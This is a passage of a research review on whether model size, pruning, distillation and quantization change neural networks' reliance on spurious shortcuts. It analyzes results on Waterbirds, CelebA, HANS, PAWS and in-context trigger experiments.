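Pham and colleagues write that moving from a pretrained ResNet-18 to a pretrained ResNet-152 lowered worst-group error on Waterbirds "by approximately 18.39%". They support this only with a graph and don't say whether the reduction is relative or in percentage points. Elsewhere they report a worst-group accuracy of 39.47% on Waterbirds under ERM, which is an error of about 60.5%. If that were the ResNet-18 result, a relative reduction would leave an error of 49.4%, and a reduction in percentage points would leave 42.1%.

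On either reading, the larger network would still do badly. Pham and colleagues compare their ERM results with those Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues obtained in 2019 using group DRO, a method that concentrates training on the group with the highest loss. Group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 84.6% on Waterbirds. The gap was also large on CelebA hair color, where group DRO reached 88.3% and ERM 58.4%. Pham and colleagues advise practitioners without group labels to use a larger pretrained model. That may be the best option available to them, but it is unlikely to remove the shortcut.

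A theoretical study of ERM, *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?* (2022), reached a similar conclusion. It derived the minority-group error for models that train only a final layer on top of random features. Making these models larger generally reduced that error or left it unchanged. Subsampling the majority group also helped these models.

### Objective, pretraining and group labels

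The two sets of experiments agree where they overlap, although they appear to conflict. When Sagawa and colleagues trained their models with ERM, worst-group error was high at every size: above 50% on CelebA and about 44% on Waterbirds. Small models had an advantage only with reweighting. On CelebA, reweighting lowered the narrowest network's worst-group error to 25.6% but did not improve the large networks over ERM.

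Increasing model size thus does harm mostly by removing a benefit that small models get from reweighting. This reweighting requires group labels, and without them small models have no comparable advantage. Compressing a network would not protect the minority groups by itself, because ERM does little to steer a small network away from the shortcut.

Pretraining probably explains why larger models sometimes improved in Pham's experiments. In Sagawa's Waterbirds models, extra size meant more random projections of the same image features. A larger pretrained ResNet has learned different and probably better features. If these make birds easier to recognize, the core feature becomes less noisy, and a model that relies on it has less to memorize. In Sagawa's simulation, size stops being harmful as the core feature becomes less noisy. Neither paper tested this explanation, and pretraining brought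 no such gain on CelebA. Better recognition of difficult birds could also lower the worst-group error without making the model rely less on the background.

In *Overparameterisation and Worst-Case Generalisation*, Menon, Rawat and Kumar (2021) showed that in certain settings, a large network's bias against rare groups is confined to its classification layers, which turn the network's internal description of an image into an answer. The description can still contain the information needed to classify the rare groups.

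They therefore left most of the trained network alone and either retrained the classification layer or changed the threshold at which the network assigns a class. On CelebA, for example, a network could label a person blond when it gives that label a probability above 20%, rather than 50%. It would then recognize more blond men but also label more dark-haired people blond. Menon and colleagues found that, with such corrections, overparameterization can improve both average and worst-group performance.

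So a large network with a 60% error on blond men in CelebA can still have learned enough about hair color to classify them correctly after a small adjustment. Choosing that adjustment requires some way to measure errors on the rare group, so knowing the groups still matters even if training never uses that knowledge.

### Learning a shortcut from a few examples

In the experiments described so far, the shortcut works for most of the training data and fails on a minority of examples. In *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) instead studied cues that appear in hardly any training images. They added a fixed pattern, such as a small square or a patch of random noise, to anywhere from one to several thousand training images of a single class. They then tested whether adding the same pattern to test images made the network more likely to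 predict that class.

Let $f_c(x)$ be the probability that the network assigns to the chosen class $c$ for image $x$, and let $x'$ be the same image with the pattern added. The spurious score is the share of test images for which

$$f_c(x') - f_c(x) > \frac{1}{\text{number of classes}}$$

In a ten-class task, an image counts toward the score if the pattern raises the probability of the class by more than ten percentage points. For the strongest noise pattern, altering one to three images out of at least 50,000 raised the score considerably. Accuracy on unaltered test images barely changed, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the shortcut.

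Natural photographs can have the same effect. Yang and colleagues removed all images of one type of setting, such as autumn scenes, from a training set, then put back a few that showed a single kind of object. In five of nine trials, ten such images made a pretrained ResNet-50 significantly more likely to mistake other objects in that setting for the chosen one.

Network size made little difference. Fully connected networks with 204,000, 335,000 and 932,000 parameters had similar scores, and so did ResNets with between 270,000 and 1.7 million. Network design mattered more. A convolutional network with 312,000 parameters was less affected than the smallest fully connected network, and another type of convolutional network, with 134 million parameters, was slightly less affected than the ResNets.

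Yang and colleagues note that this runs counter to Sagawa's finding and suggest that the type of correlation may be responsible, which seems likely. In their training data, the added pattern appears only with the chosen class, so there are no exceptions to memorize, and a large network's ability to store exceptions doesn't make the cue more useful to it. All the networks compared were also large enough to learn a single pattern, and the range of sizes within each design was fairly narrow.

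Pattern strength predicted the scores much better than model size did. Patterns that changed the image more had higher scores, with correlations between 0.84 and 0.98 on the three datasets. This matches Hermann and colleagues' finding that networks rely more on features that are easier to extract. Penalizing large weights or adding noise to the training images reduced the scores, but neither removed the shortcut completely.

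### When a model's memory is full

Almost all networks in practical use would be large enough to memorize exceptions like these. A list marking the 1,387 blond men in CelebA would fit in about 3,200 parameters. This estimate, like the one for Waterbirds, uses the storage rate that Morris and colleagues measured in language models.

Storing each parameter more precisely adds little capacity. When Morris and colleagues doubled the precision from 16 to 32 bits, average capacity rose only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

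They also found that the amount of random data a model memorizes rises with the size of the dataset, then levels off when the model reaches its capacity. One model with 6.86 million parameters had a capacity of about 25 million bits. Each random sequence had 64 symbols drawn from 2,048 possibilities, or 704 bits, so the model could hold about 36,000 sequences.

A model trained on real text can learn general patterns as well as memorize details. Morris and colleagues separated memorization from generalization by comparing each model with a reference model trained on much more text. They counted as memorized any information a model stored about its training sequences beyond what the reference model could predict. Models largely memorized small training sets. As the amount of data approached a model's capacity, its predictions on new text got worse. Once the data exceeded that capacity, the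 predictions improved quickly, and the model stored less information about individual sequences.

Morris and colleagues mention a possible reason for this. A model that can no longer store examples separately has to save space by using information that several examples share, and this information also helps with new text.

If the same thing happened in a task with a shortcut, a full memory would not necessarily lead the network to the core feature, because a shortcut is also information that many examples share. The background of a Waterbirds image gives the right answer for 95% of the training set, so using it saves space efficiently. In Sagawa's experiments, small models avoided the shortcut because they couldn't memorize the exceptions and the reweighted loss penalized errors on them heavily. Under ERM, which penalized those errors only lightly, limited capacity did not help.

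A model also doesn't need to fill its memory before it generalizes. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* tested this with small transformers that learned division in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around at a prime $p$. In grokking, a network fits its training data long before it does well on new examples. If spare capacity were enough to cause this delay, the delay should appear as soon as a model is large enough to memorize the training set. For $p = 113$, the training set contains about 43,000 bits of answers, which would take about 55,000 parameters to memorize at the 0.785 bits per parameter measured for these models.

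Models well above the size needed to memorize the data still generalized without any delay. What mattered was which process was faster. To time memorization on its own, the researchers trained the same models on random answers with the same amount of information. If $f$ is the fraction of a model's capacity that the data would fill, the number of passes through the data needed to memorize it was roughly

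$$T_{\text{mem}} \approx 12.07\, e^{11.11 f}$$

A model takes about 3,100 passes to memorize data that fills half its capacity, but only about 37 if the data fills a tenth. Larger models also learned the division rule faster, but increasing size sped up memorization more. The delay began near the size at which memorizing became as fast as learning the rule. Across ten primes, the predicted and observed sizes had a rank correlation of 0.988, although the delay typically began at a size about 32% smaller than predicted.

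The difference in tasks may explain why the two studies reached different conclusions about full memory. Modular division follows an exact rule that a small network can learn completely, but no model of this size can predict text perfectly. Neither study included a shortcut.

The timing result still suggests another way size could matter. A larger network would probably memorize the exceptions to a shortcut sooner, after which they would no longer supply the gradient that could move it toward the intended rule. A smaller network would keep making errors on the exceptions for longer, so it would have more time to learn the rule, provided it is large enough to compute it. Researchers could test this by training networks of several sizes on the same shortcut task and recording when each one memorizes the exceptions and when it begins to use the core feature.

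## Pruned and distilled models

People who need a small network often train a large one and compress it. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) explain in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* that networks that start out small have not matched the accuracy of large networks whose weights are removed later. A compressed network has few parameters, but at least part of what it has learned comes from a larger network. Compression might preserve the larger network's better features or remove them and leave the shortcut.

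### Ways of compressing a network

Magnitude pruning removes the weights closest to zero by setting them to zero, on the assumption that they matter least. This usually happens in stages during training, so the remaining weights can adjust. Sparsity is the share of weights removed, so a network at 90% sparsity keeps one weight in ten. Head pruning removes whole attention heads from a transformer, starting with those that affect its predictions least.

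Quantization keeps all the weights but stores each one with fewer bits, for instance 8 instead of 32. This often does little harm, perhaps because the extra bits add little capacity. Morris and colleagues found that doubling the precision of their models' parameters barely increased how much the models could store.

Distillation trains a small network, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of a large one, the teacher. A common loss combines this aim with the ordinary loss $\ell$ on the correct labels:

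$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\, T^2\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_T^{\text{teacher}} \,\|\, p_T^{\text{student}}\big) + (1-\alpha)\,\ell$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two aims, and the temperature $T$ flattens both networks' probabilities. With two possible answers, a teacher that gives one answer a probability of 98% at $T = 1$ gives it 73% at $T = 4$. The higher temperature makes differences in the teacher's probabilities easier for the student to learn.

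Unlike a pruned or quantized network, a student has to build its features at its final size, with only the teacher's outputs as guidance.

### BERT with fewer weights

In *Robustness Challenges in Model Distillation and Pruning for Natural Language Understanding*, Du, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021) compressed BERT-base and tested it on MNLI, the fact-checking dataset FEVER, and QQP, where a model decides whether two questions mean the same thing. They fine-tuned every model with the same settings and averaged the results of three runs.

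Each task also had challenge tests that penalize its known shortcuts. HANS, with its misleading word overlap, served for MNLI, and FEVER had two sets of 712 examples. For QQP they used two sets called PAWS, whose sentence pairs share nearly all their words but often differ in meaning. One contains 8,000 pairs from Wikipedia and the other 677 pairs from QQP. Pruning during fine-tuning gave these accuracies:

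| Sparsity | MNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS (Wikipedia) | PAWS (QQP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.2% | 59.8% | 90.9% | 48.9% | 34.7% |
| 20% | 84.4% | 55.5% | 90.7% | 47.2% | 33.5% |
| 40% | 84.0% | 54.7% | 90.5% | 46.6% | 32.4% |
| 60% | 83.4% | 52.8% | 90.2% | 45.9% | 31.8% |
| 70% | 81.8% | 52.2% | 89.5% | 45.4% | 30.7% |

Removing 60% of the weights lowered the MNLI score by less than a point but the HANS score by seven points. On FEVER, ordinary accuracy stayed steady at the same sparsity, but the challenge scores fell by 2.0 and 1.2 points. Head pruning had a similar effect. Without 28 of its 144 attention heads, BERT still scored at least 84.0% on MNLI, but its HANS accuracy dropped to between 53.7% and 55.5%.

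More than half of the seven-point drop on HANS had already happened at 20% sparsity. A model with 87 million parameters left still has plenty of capacity, so the early loss may come from damage to what BERT had learned rather than from limited capacity. However, HANS scores vary a lot between training runs, so an average of three runs is uncertain.

To compare models whose ordinary accuracy also changes, Du and colleagues express the gap between the two tests as a share of ordinary accuracy. They then divide the compressed model's gap by that of the original BERT:

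$$\Delta = \frac{A_{\text{ordinary}} - A_{\text{challenge}}}{A_{\text{ordinary}}}, \qquad F_{\text{bias}} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{compressed}}}{\Delta_{\text{BERT}}}$$

A relative bias above 1 means that compression widened the gap. For MNLI at 60% sparsity,

$$F_{\text{bias}} = \frac{(83.4 - 52.8)/83.4}{(84.2 - 59.8)/84.2} = \frac{0.367}{0.290} \approx 1.27$$

Averaged over the three tasks, the ratio rose from 1.09 at 20% sparsity to 1.13 at 60%.

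The ratio can also fall when a model gets worse overall. A model that scored 60% on MNLI and 50% on HANS would have a relative bias of 0.58 and would look far less biased than BERT, even though it could barely do the task. This happened on a small scale in Du's results between 60% and 70% sparsity. HANS accuracy fell further, but the MNLI ratio dropped from 1.27 to 1.25 because ordinary accuracy fell too.

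### What a HANS score near 50% means

A pruned model's HANS score could fall toward 50% because the model has lost ability and is guessing more often, or because it is following the cue more often. A model that always follows the cue also scores 50% overall, as TinyBERT very nearly did. Du and colleagues give only the overall HANS scores, so readers can't tell which explanation is right.

The PAWS results are more informative because BERT started below 50%, so more guessing alone would have raised its accuracy toward 50%. Instead, accuracy fell on both PAWS sets at every pruning step, as it would if the model relied more on word overlap. By 70% sparsity, it had fallen 3.5 points on the Wikipedia set, or about 280 pairs.

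If pruning leaves a model able to detect shared words but not to use their order, its lost ability and its added reliance on shared words can also be the same change.

Du and colleagues also split MNLI's ordinary test examples into easy ones, which a classifier can get right from the second sentence alone, and hard ones. The model scored 16.1 points higher on the easy examples at 40% sparsity and 22.7 points higher at 85%. They conclude that compressed models overfit the easy examples. However, any loss of ability would probably lower scores more on the hard examples, and they found training unstable above 70% sparsity, so the 85% model was probably worse at the task in general.

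Their attempted remedy is better evidence on capacity. They recorded how much each training example's loss varied across five pruned versions of BERT and treated examples with little variation as easy. They then trained the pruned model to match a full-size BERT teacher, whose probabilities they flattened on easy examples. On the easiest MNLI examples, a teacher probability of 98% would become about 83%.

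At 40% sparsity, this raised HANS accuracy from 54.7% to 58.6%, close to the original 59.8%, and left MNLI accuracy at 84.2%. Ordinary distillation from the same teacher reached 56.2% on HANS. All three 40%-sparse models had the same number of weights, so most of the drop in HANS accuracy at that size was not due to a lack of capacity.

### Size or method

Distilled models have fewer parameters than their teachers, so a comparison between the two can't separate the effect of distillation from that of size. Du and colleagues therefore included models of about the same size that they had obtained in other ways:

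| Model | Parameters | MNLI | HANS | Average relative bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT pruned to 40% sparsity | 65.4 million | 84.0% | 54.7% | 1.101 |
| Six layers, pretrained from scratch | 66 million | 81.6% | 52.2% | 1.130 |
| First six layers of BERT | 66 million | 80.8% | 51.6% | 1.155 |
| DistilBERT (distilled) | 66 million | 82.3% | 51.2% | 1.159 |
| MiniLM (distilled) | 66 million | 83.1% | 51.4% | 1.162 |

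They conclude that compression plays a significant role in the distilled models' poor robustness, but the results support a weaker claim. The six-layer model pretrained from scratch had a relative bias 0.13 above BERT's, compared with 0.16 for the distilled models, so about four-fifths of the increase appeared without distillation. On QQP, DistilBERT had the lowest relative bias of the four six-layer models.

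The models were also distilled on general text, before any training on MNLI. Any shortcuts specific to MNLI therefore came from fine-tuning, which was the same for all of them.

The pruned model did better than the others with the same number of parameters. It kept all twelve of BERT's layers, while the others had six. Merrill and Sabharwal found that depth helps transformers track rearrangements much more than width does. Something similar may apply to word order, but Du and colleagues did not test this.

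In *Unknown-Traffic Detection, Calibration and Shortcut Reliance in Distilled Encrypted-Traffic Classifiers*, Abbasi (2026) used a planted shortcut to separate the effect of size from that of distillation. The networks had to identify which of 102 web services had produced a sample of encrypted internet traffic. The students had about 101,000 parameters, and the main teacher was a group of five networks with 11.3 million parameters in total. Unless the shortcut was perfectly reliable, the students relied on it about twice as much as the teacher did. This was true whether the students learned from a teacher or only from the correct labels, so the difference came from size.

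Distillation did pass on something else. Students that never encountered the shortcut still became overconfident when their teacher relied on it.

*Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025) also found that teachers consistently outperformed their smaller students on both ordinary and challenge tests. Since the students did worse even on the ordinary tests, weaker general ability probably explains part of the gap on the challenge tests.

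The choice of distillation method matters more when the data used for distillation contains a spurious correlation. *Investigating the Robustness of Subtask Distillation under Spurious Correlation* (2026) added artificial cues to images and found that the accuracy of simple distillation methods fell almost to chance on the test data. SubDistill, a method that matches the teacher more closely, still performed well.

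*Anti-Shortcut Distillation via Temporal Negative Knowledge Transfer* (2026) discourages the student from using the features its teacher used early in training, when shortcuts tend to dominate. Ordinary accuracy was higher than with standard distillation in 12 of 13 teacher–student pairs. However, the paper warns that severely compressed students may still need simple cues to tell the classes apart, in which case discouraging those cues could leave them with no better features to use.

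### Which images pruned networks get wrong

In 2019, Hooker and colleagues examined which images a network classifies less accurately after some of its weights are removed. They trained 30 networks at each level of pruning to separate the effect of pruning from chance differences between runs. Removing 90% of ResNet-50's weights lowered its accuracy on ImageNet from 76.7% to 72.6%.

The loss of accuracy was uneven across classes. In 637 of the 1,000 classes, accuracy changed by significantly more or less than the overall fall would predict. With 8-bit quantization, the number was 119 or 144, depending on the method. About 50 classes would show a significant difference by chance, so the 58 found with 16-bit quantization are not evidence of harm.

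They then selected the images where the most common prediction among the pruned networks differed from that among the unpruned ones. At 90% sparsity, these made up about 10% of the ImageNet test set. Unpruned networks also did poorly on them, with an accuracy of 39.8%.

In one study, 85 participants judged that 20% of the images on which the network's answer changed had a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 9% of the other images. They judged that 59% showed several objects (against 40%) and that 44% required a fine distinction, such as between two kinds of crab (against 9%). A changed answer on an image with any of these traits is weak evidence that the network has taken a shortcut.

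In a follow-up, *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) pruned a ResNet-18 trained on the CelebA hair-color task, where gender is the spurious feature. At 95% sparsity, overall accuracy fell from 94.7% to 93.4%. The rate at which the network mislabeled non-blond men as blond rose by 49.5%, while the same error for women rose by 6.3%. Hooker and colleagues interpret this to mean that pruning sacrifices accuracy on underrepresented groups.

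The relative changes look different once converted to error rates:

| Error | Unpruned | 95% sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| Labels a man with other hair as blond | 0.93% | 1.39% |
| Labels a woman with other hair as blond | 4.12% | 4.38% |
| Misses that a man is blond | 62.7% | 67.9% |
| Misses that a woman is blond | 19.1% | 26.8% |

The 49.5% increase amounts to less than half a percentage point. More importantly, a network that relied more on gender would call fewer men and more women blond, whereas the pruned networks called more dark-haired men blond and missed more blond women. Accuracy did fall by about five points on blond men, the group on which the shortcut fails, but it fell by almost eight on blond women. A general loss of ability fits these results better than a stronger shortcut.

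In *Bias in Pruned Vision Models*, Iofinova, Peste and Alistarh (2023) returned to CelebA with longer training. They removed the smallest weights across the whole network, whereas Hooker and colleagues had removed the same share of weights from every layer. Their ResNet-18 networks, trained on 40 attributes at once, became slightly more accurate with pruning, from 90.4% unpruned to 91.5% at 99% sparsity.

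One study of pruned networks measured bias amplification. For hair color, this would be the share of women among the people a network labels blond, minus the share among people who are actually blond. If women made up 94% of blond people in the test set but 97% of those the network labeled blond, bias amplification would be 0.03. Bias amplification changed little up to 90% sparsity, rose slightly by 95% and rose more clearly after that. Adjusting the threshold for each attribute, without using gender or age, almost eliminated the effect of pruning up to 90% sparsity.

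The number of attributes a network was trained on affected bias amplification about as much as extreme pruning did. Unpruned networks trained on one attribute amplified bias about as much as networks trained on all 40 and then pruned to remove 99.5% of their weights. Pruning the single-attribute networks had very little further effect.

Iofinova and colleagues also planted a cue by adding a small yellow square to most of the training images that had a given attribute and to a few that didn't, or by turning those images gray. All the networks, including the unpruned ones, learned to rely on the cue, and pruning increased that reliance only slightly.

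### Networks that are robust and easy to prune

In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) found that networks trained with a larger learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, relied more on the core feature and were also easier to prune. If pruning mainly removed the core feature, these networks should have been harder to prune. They tested the networks' reliance on the core feature with data where the cue no longer predicts the label. They measured tolerance to pruning by removing between 10% and 90% of a network's units and calculating the average share of its accuracy that remained.

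One task used handwritten digits whose color matched the label in all but 2.5% of the training images. Depending on the learning rate, ResNet-18's accuracy ranged from 68.3% to 91.5%, and the share of that accuracy it kept after pruning ranged from 25% to 77%. Both were higher with large learning rates, and this pattern held across several other datasets and network designs. The gain was smaller for a pretrained transformer on CelebA, where worst-group accuracy rose from 40.9% to 48.2%.

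Barsbey and colleagues attribute the robustness to confident mistakes. Early in training, the network follows the shortcut, and large steps make its outputs grow quickly. Suppose that it has two answers to choose from and that its log-odds have size $k$ on every example, in favor of the right answer on ordinary examples and the wrong one on exceptions. The losses are then

$$\ell_{\text{ordinary}} = \log(1 + e^{-k}), \qquad \ell_{\text{exception}} = \log(1 + e^{k})$$

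If 2.5% of the examples are exceptions, they account for about 10% of the total loss at $k = 1$ and 95% at $k = 5$. A large learning rate thus acts somewhat like giving the exceptions more weight, but without requiring group labels. With a small learning rate, the network can keep the shortcut and gradually memorize the exceptions. The networks in which the exceptions' share of the loss peaked highest also ended up most accurate, which supports this account but is only a correlation.

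The choice of learning rate also mattered more for larger networks. On the colored digits, the lowest and highest accuracies across learning rates were:

| Network | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 72.7% | 76.1% |
| ResNet-18 | 68.3% | 91.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 55.7% | 86.4% |

The ResNets did worse than the fully connected network at their worst settings and much better at their best. The range of learning rates differed between networks, so the extremes are not strictly comparable. Even so, a study that compared small and large networks at a single learning rate could find either size more prone to shortcuts.

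In these experiments, the learning rate made the networks both robust and compressible before any pruning took place, so the results don't show that compression makes a network robust. They do show that a network can rely on the core feature and still have many unnecessary units.

### Quantized models and large language models

*Less Precise Can Be More Reliable* (Bouguerra, Montoya and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of quantization and spurious cues, tested ten models that, like CLIP, match images with text descriptions. It applied 16 quantization methods and ran more than 700,000 evaluations. Quantization often improved how well the models' confidence matched their accuracy, and it could make them more robust to image noise, but it also increased their reliance on spurious correlations.

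The proposed explanation is that quantization adds noise to the fine detail in a model's internal representations, so the model depends more on coarse features. These features survive image noise well, but they can include the background.

Their measure of added reliance has a weakness similar to that of Du's ratio. It compares the relative loss of accuracy on images where the usual cue misleads with the relative loss on images where it helps. If quantization lowered accuracy from 80% to 76% on the helpful images and from 60% to 56% on the misleading ones, the relative losses would be 5% and 6.7%. The measure would count that difference as added reliance, although accuracy fell by four percentage points on both.

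Token pruning speeds up an image transformer by discarding patches of the picture, so it compresses the input instead of the weights. *When Masking Helps or Hurts Robustness in Compressed CLIP* (2026) reports that background patches ranked above bird patches in all four groups of Waterbirds, while the order was reversed on CelebA. On Waterbirds, keeping only the highest-ranked patches could therefore remove the bird (the core feature) and leave the background (the shortcut), whatever the size of the network.

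For large language models, there is more evidence about lost abilities than about reliance on spurious cues. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) found that pruned models could often still pick an answer from a list when they could no longer produce it themselves. In the Qwen family, smaller models more often lost both abilities. Multiple-choice tests can therefore miss much of the damage from pruning, and the damage they do detect may not involve a shortcut.

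It is also uncertain whether pruning removes rare patterns first, as Hooker's results suggest. *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (2026) describes earlier work that split the internal activity of language models into features and tracked them through pruning. Rarely active features survived better than common ones, but a feature's survival did not reliably indicate how much it affected the model's output.

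## Shortcuts in language models of different sizes

Fine-tuning can build a shortcut into a language model's weights, as happened with the compressed BERT models. A model can also pick up a shortcut from its prompt, without any change to its weights. For example, if the prompt contains a few reviews labeled positive or negative, and every positive one happens to end with the same word, the model may treat that word as the sign of a positive review. In fine-tuning experiments, larger models have mostly relied on shortcuts less, but the best-known experiments with prompts seemed to show the opposite.

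### Learning from a few counterexamples

Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, fine-tuned two sizes of BERT on MNLI and tested them on HANS, where word overlap misleads on half the pairs. They did the same with RoBERTa, which has BERT's design but about ten times as much pretraining text. They also trained one BERT-base from random parameters. The figures are averages of five runs:

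| Model | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, no pretraining | 67.9% | 49.9% |
| BERT-base | 84.5% | 62.5% |
| BERT-large | 86.2% | 71.4% |
| RoBERTa-base | 87.4% | 74.1% |
| RoBERTa-large | 89.1% | 77.1% |

BERT-large has three times as many parameters as BERT-base (340 million against 110 million) and scored 8.9 points higher on HANS. RoBERTa-base is no larger than BERT-base but scored 11.6 points higher. BERT-base without pretraining scored no better than guessing.

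Tu and colleagues showed that pretrained models' success on HANS depends on counterexamples in the MNLI training data, not just on the variety of their pretraining text. By their count, MNLI has 727 pairs in which the second sentence uses only words from the first but does not follow from it. They took all the pairs in which the second sentence does not follow from the first, ranked them by word overlap, and removed those with the most. After they removed 6.4% of the training data, or about 25,000 pairs, most of the pretrained models were close to guessing on HANS. Removing the same number of pairs at random did no harm. The pretrained models had thus learned not to rely on word overlap from a small minority of the fine-tuning examples. RoBERTa-large did slightly better than the others as counterexamples became scarcer.

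Size helped less on PAWS, the test of whether two questions with the same words mean the same thing. BERT-large scored 40.1% and BERT-base 36.1%, but RoBERTa-large did worse than RoBERTa-base, with large differences between runs. The training data for this task has only 247 counterexamples of the PAWS type, and they are harder to learn from. When Tu and colleagues trained directly on examples from each test, every model quickly reached 100% on HANS, but about 12,000 PAWS examples brought them only to around 90%.

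### Why a larger model may need fewer counterexamples

On the description-length account, pretraining reduces the number of bits needed to learn the robust rule. Listing the exceptions among MNLI's high-overlap pairs takes about 2,350 bits by Tu's count. Learning English word order from scratch seems to take more than that, so listing the exceptions would be the shorter option unless word order also helped with other pairs. A pretrained model has already learned much about word order from predicting text and only has to connect it to the answer.

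According to *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023), Lovering and colleagues found in 2021 that a feature's influence on a fine-tuned model can be predicted from how easy the feature is to extract after pretraining and how much evidence the fine-tuning data provides for it. A larger model could therefore have an advantage even with identical fine-tuning data. Models of any size can easily detect word overlap, so extra size probably makes the core feature easier to extract but makes little difference to how easily the model detects overlap.

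Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022), in *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, looked for this advantage before fine-tuning. They compared how well base and large models predicted the words of 3,000 new sentences. The large models' perplexity (a measure of prediction error) was 4% to 8% lower on likely sentences and 15% to 33% lower on unlikely ones. Larger models thus gain most on rare patterns. Counterexamples to a shortcut are also rare, so this gain may help larger models learn from them, but Bandel and colleagues acknowledge that this link is still speculative.

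Their fine-tuning results, for the most general HANS cue, also show how slowly smaller models abandon it:

| Model | One pass: cue right | One pass: cue wrong | Six passes: cue right | Six passes: cue wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 97.3% | 3.6% | 62.0% | 43.5% |
| BERT-large | 91.1% | 27.6% | 82.6% | 68.0% |
| RoBERTa-base | 99.4% | 9.7% | 98.0% | 76.8% |
| RoBERTa-large | 99.8% | 81.4% | 99.6% | 92.4% |

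Bandel and colleagues measure reliance on the cue by the gap in accuracy between the two kinds of pair. BERT-base's gap shrank from 94 points to 18, but its average accuracy over both kinds only rose from 50% to 53%, so it had largely gone from following the cue to guessing. BERT-large reached an average of 75%. More training removed most of RoBERTa-base's disadvantage, so comparing the RoBERTa models after a single pass through the training data would have exaggerated the effect of size.

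In the paraphrase tests, the large models always got more of the misleading pairs right than the base models did, but never more than 42%. In two of the four comparisons, the large models had a slightly wider gap.

### Fine-tuning at larger scales

BERT-large is tiny by current standards. The best comparison among much larger models comes from Tülu 3, a family of open chat models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, all fine-tuned on the same data. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) looked for habits that the models had picked up from accidental patterns in that data. For example, the models gave much shorter answers to questions in Malay and left out any introduction when a request contained the phrase "Write a Python function". To measure a habit, the researchers added its trigger to ordinary prompts and recorded how much more often the behavior appeared.

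All three sizes of model clearly learned the habits. The 8-billion-parameter model showed them most consistently, but there was no obvious trend with size, and a fiftyfold increase made little difference. This fits Tu's finding that models need counterexamples. Fine-tuning data has examples of when to use a behavior but few of when not to, so a large model gets little more evidence against the habit than a small one.

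Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, planted spurious patterns in their training data. In one of their nine training sets, correct answers contained a date that had nothing to do with the question. They trained Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters on versions of these sets in which 10% or 90% of the examples had the planted pattern. Larger models may have been more robust overall, but Shuieh and colleagues call that result inconclusive.

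The share of counterexamples seems to matter in reinforcement learning too. In *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), a cue in the prompt often accompanied training tasks that called for a search tool. When at least 80% of the training examples with the cue called for search, the cue also made the trained model search on math problems, where searching didn't help. At 70% or below, the effect largely disappeared.

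### Trigger words in the prompt

In-context learning means picking up a task from solved examples in the prompt. Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) planted shortcuts in such examples in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*. In most of their tasks, the model had to classify a review as positive or negative after seeing four solved examples. They added a trigger to the end of each example with one of the labels, say "positive". The trigger was either a common word or the sentence "This is a shortcut." They added the same trigger to test reviews with the other label, so a model would get these wrong if it followed the trigger instead of judging the review itself.

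Tang and colleagues tested two sizes of GPT-2 and four sizes of OPT, an open model family from Meta. The trigger lowered accuracy substantially only when it appeared in both the examples and the test reviews. Putting it in just one of them changed accuracy by a few points. Accuracy fell further as model size increased, so they concluded that larger models are more likely to exploit shortcuts.

A larger fall can also mean that a model had more accuracy to lose. The smaller GPT-2 scored 50.2% on one set of movie reviews without a trigger, which is no better than guessing. The word trigger lowered its accuracy by 0.2 points and the larger GPT-2's by 51 points, to 12%. That score is far below chance, which shows that the larger model followed the trigger. Because the smaller model was already guessing, its small fall is not evidence that it ignored the trigger. The smaller model could also learn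 a shortcut from a prompt, since the sentence trigger lowered its accuracy on product reviews from 52% to 10%.

The OPT models are a better test because all of them could do the tasks. These are their averages over the four classification datasets, calculated from Tang's results:

| OPT model | No trigger | Lost to word | Left after word | Lost to sentence | Left after sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
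| 1.3 billion | 84.1% | 8.8 | 75.3% | 29.6 | 54.5% |
| 2.7 billion | 82.7% | 5.4 | 77.3% | 30.9 | 51.9% |
| 6.7 billion | 86.8% | 9.4 | 77.4% | 29.5 | 57.3% |
| 13 billion | 90.0% | 18.9 | 71.1% | 32.9 | 57.1% |

With the sentence trigger, the largest model lost 3.3 points more than the smallest but still ended up 2.6 points ahead. It also lost a slightly smaller share of its accuracy above chance (82% against 87%). With the word trigger, however, the largest model lost 47% of its accuracy above chance, compared with 26% for the smallest, and finished with the lowest score of the four. The three smaller models show no clear trend. The evidence that larger models in this family rely more on shortcuts therefore comes from only one model and one kind of trigger.

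Tang and colleagues report the same trend for a task where the model had to pick out a name or date from a sentence. The GPT-2 results mostly fit this trend, but in the OPT family the largest model lost less than the smallest in all four comparisons.

### Noticing a pattern as an ability

There is still good reason to expect larger models to use some shortcuts that smaller ones don't, because a model has to detect a pattern in a prompt to follow it. In their survey *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning*, Song, Li and colleagues (2024) list several studies in which larger models used shortcuts more. They suggest this is because larger models learn more from the examples, whether the examples teach the task or the shortcut. When Tang's models were given eight examples in the prompt, a trigger in just one of them was enough to lower accuracy.

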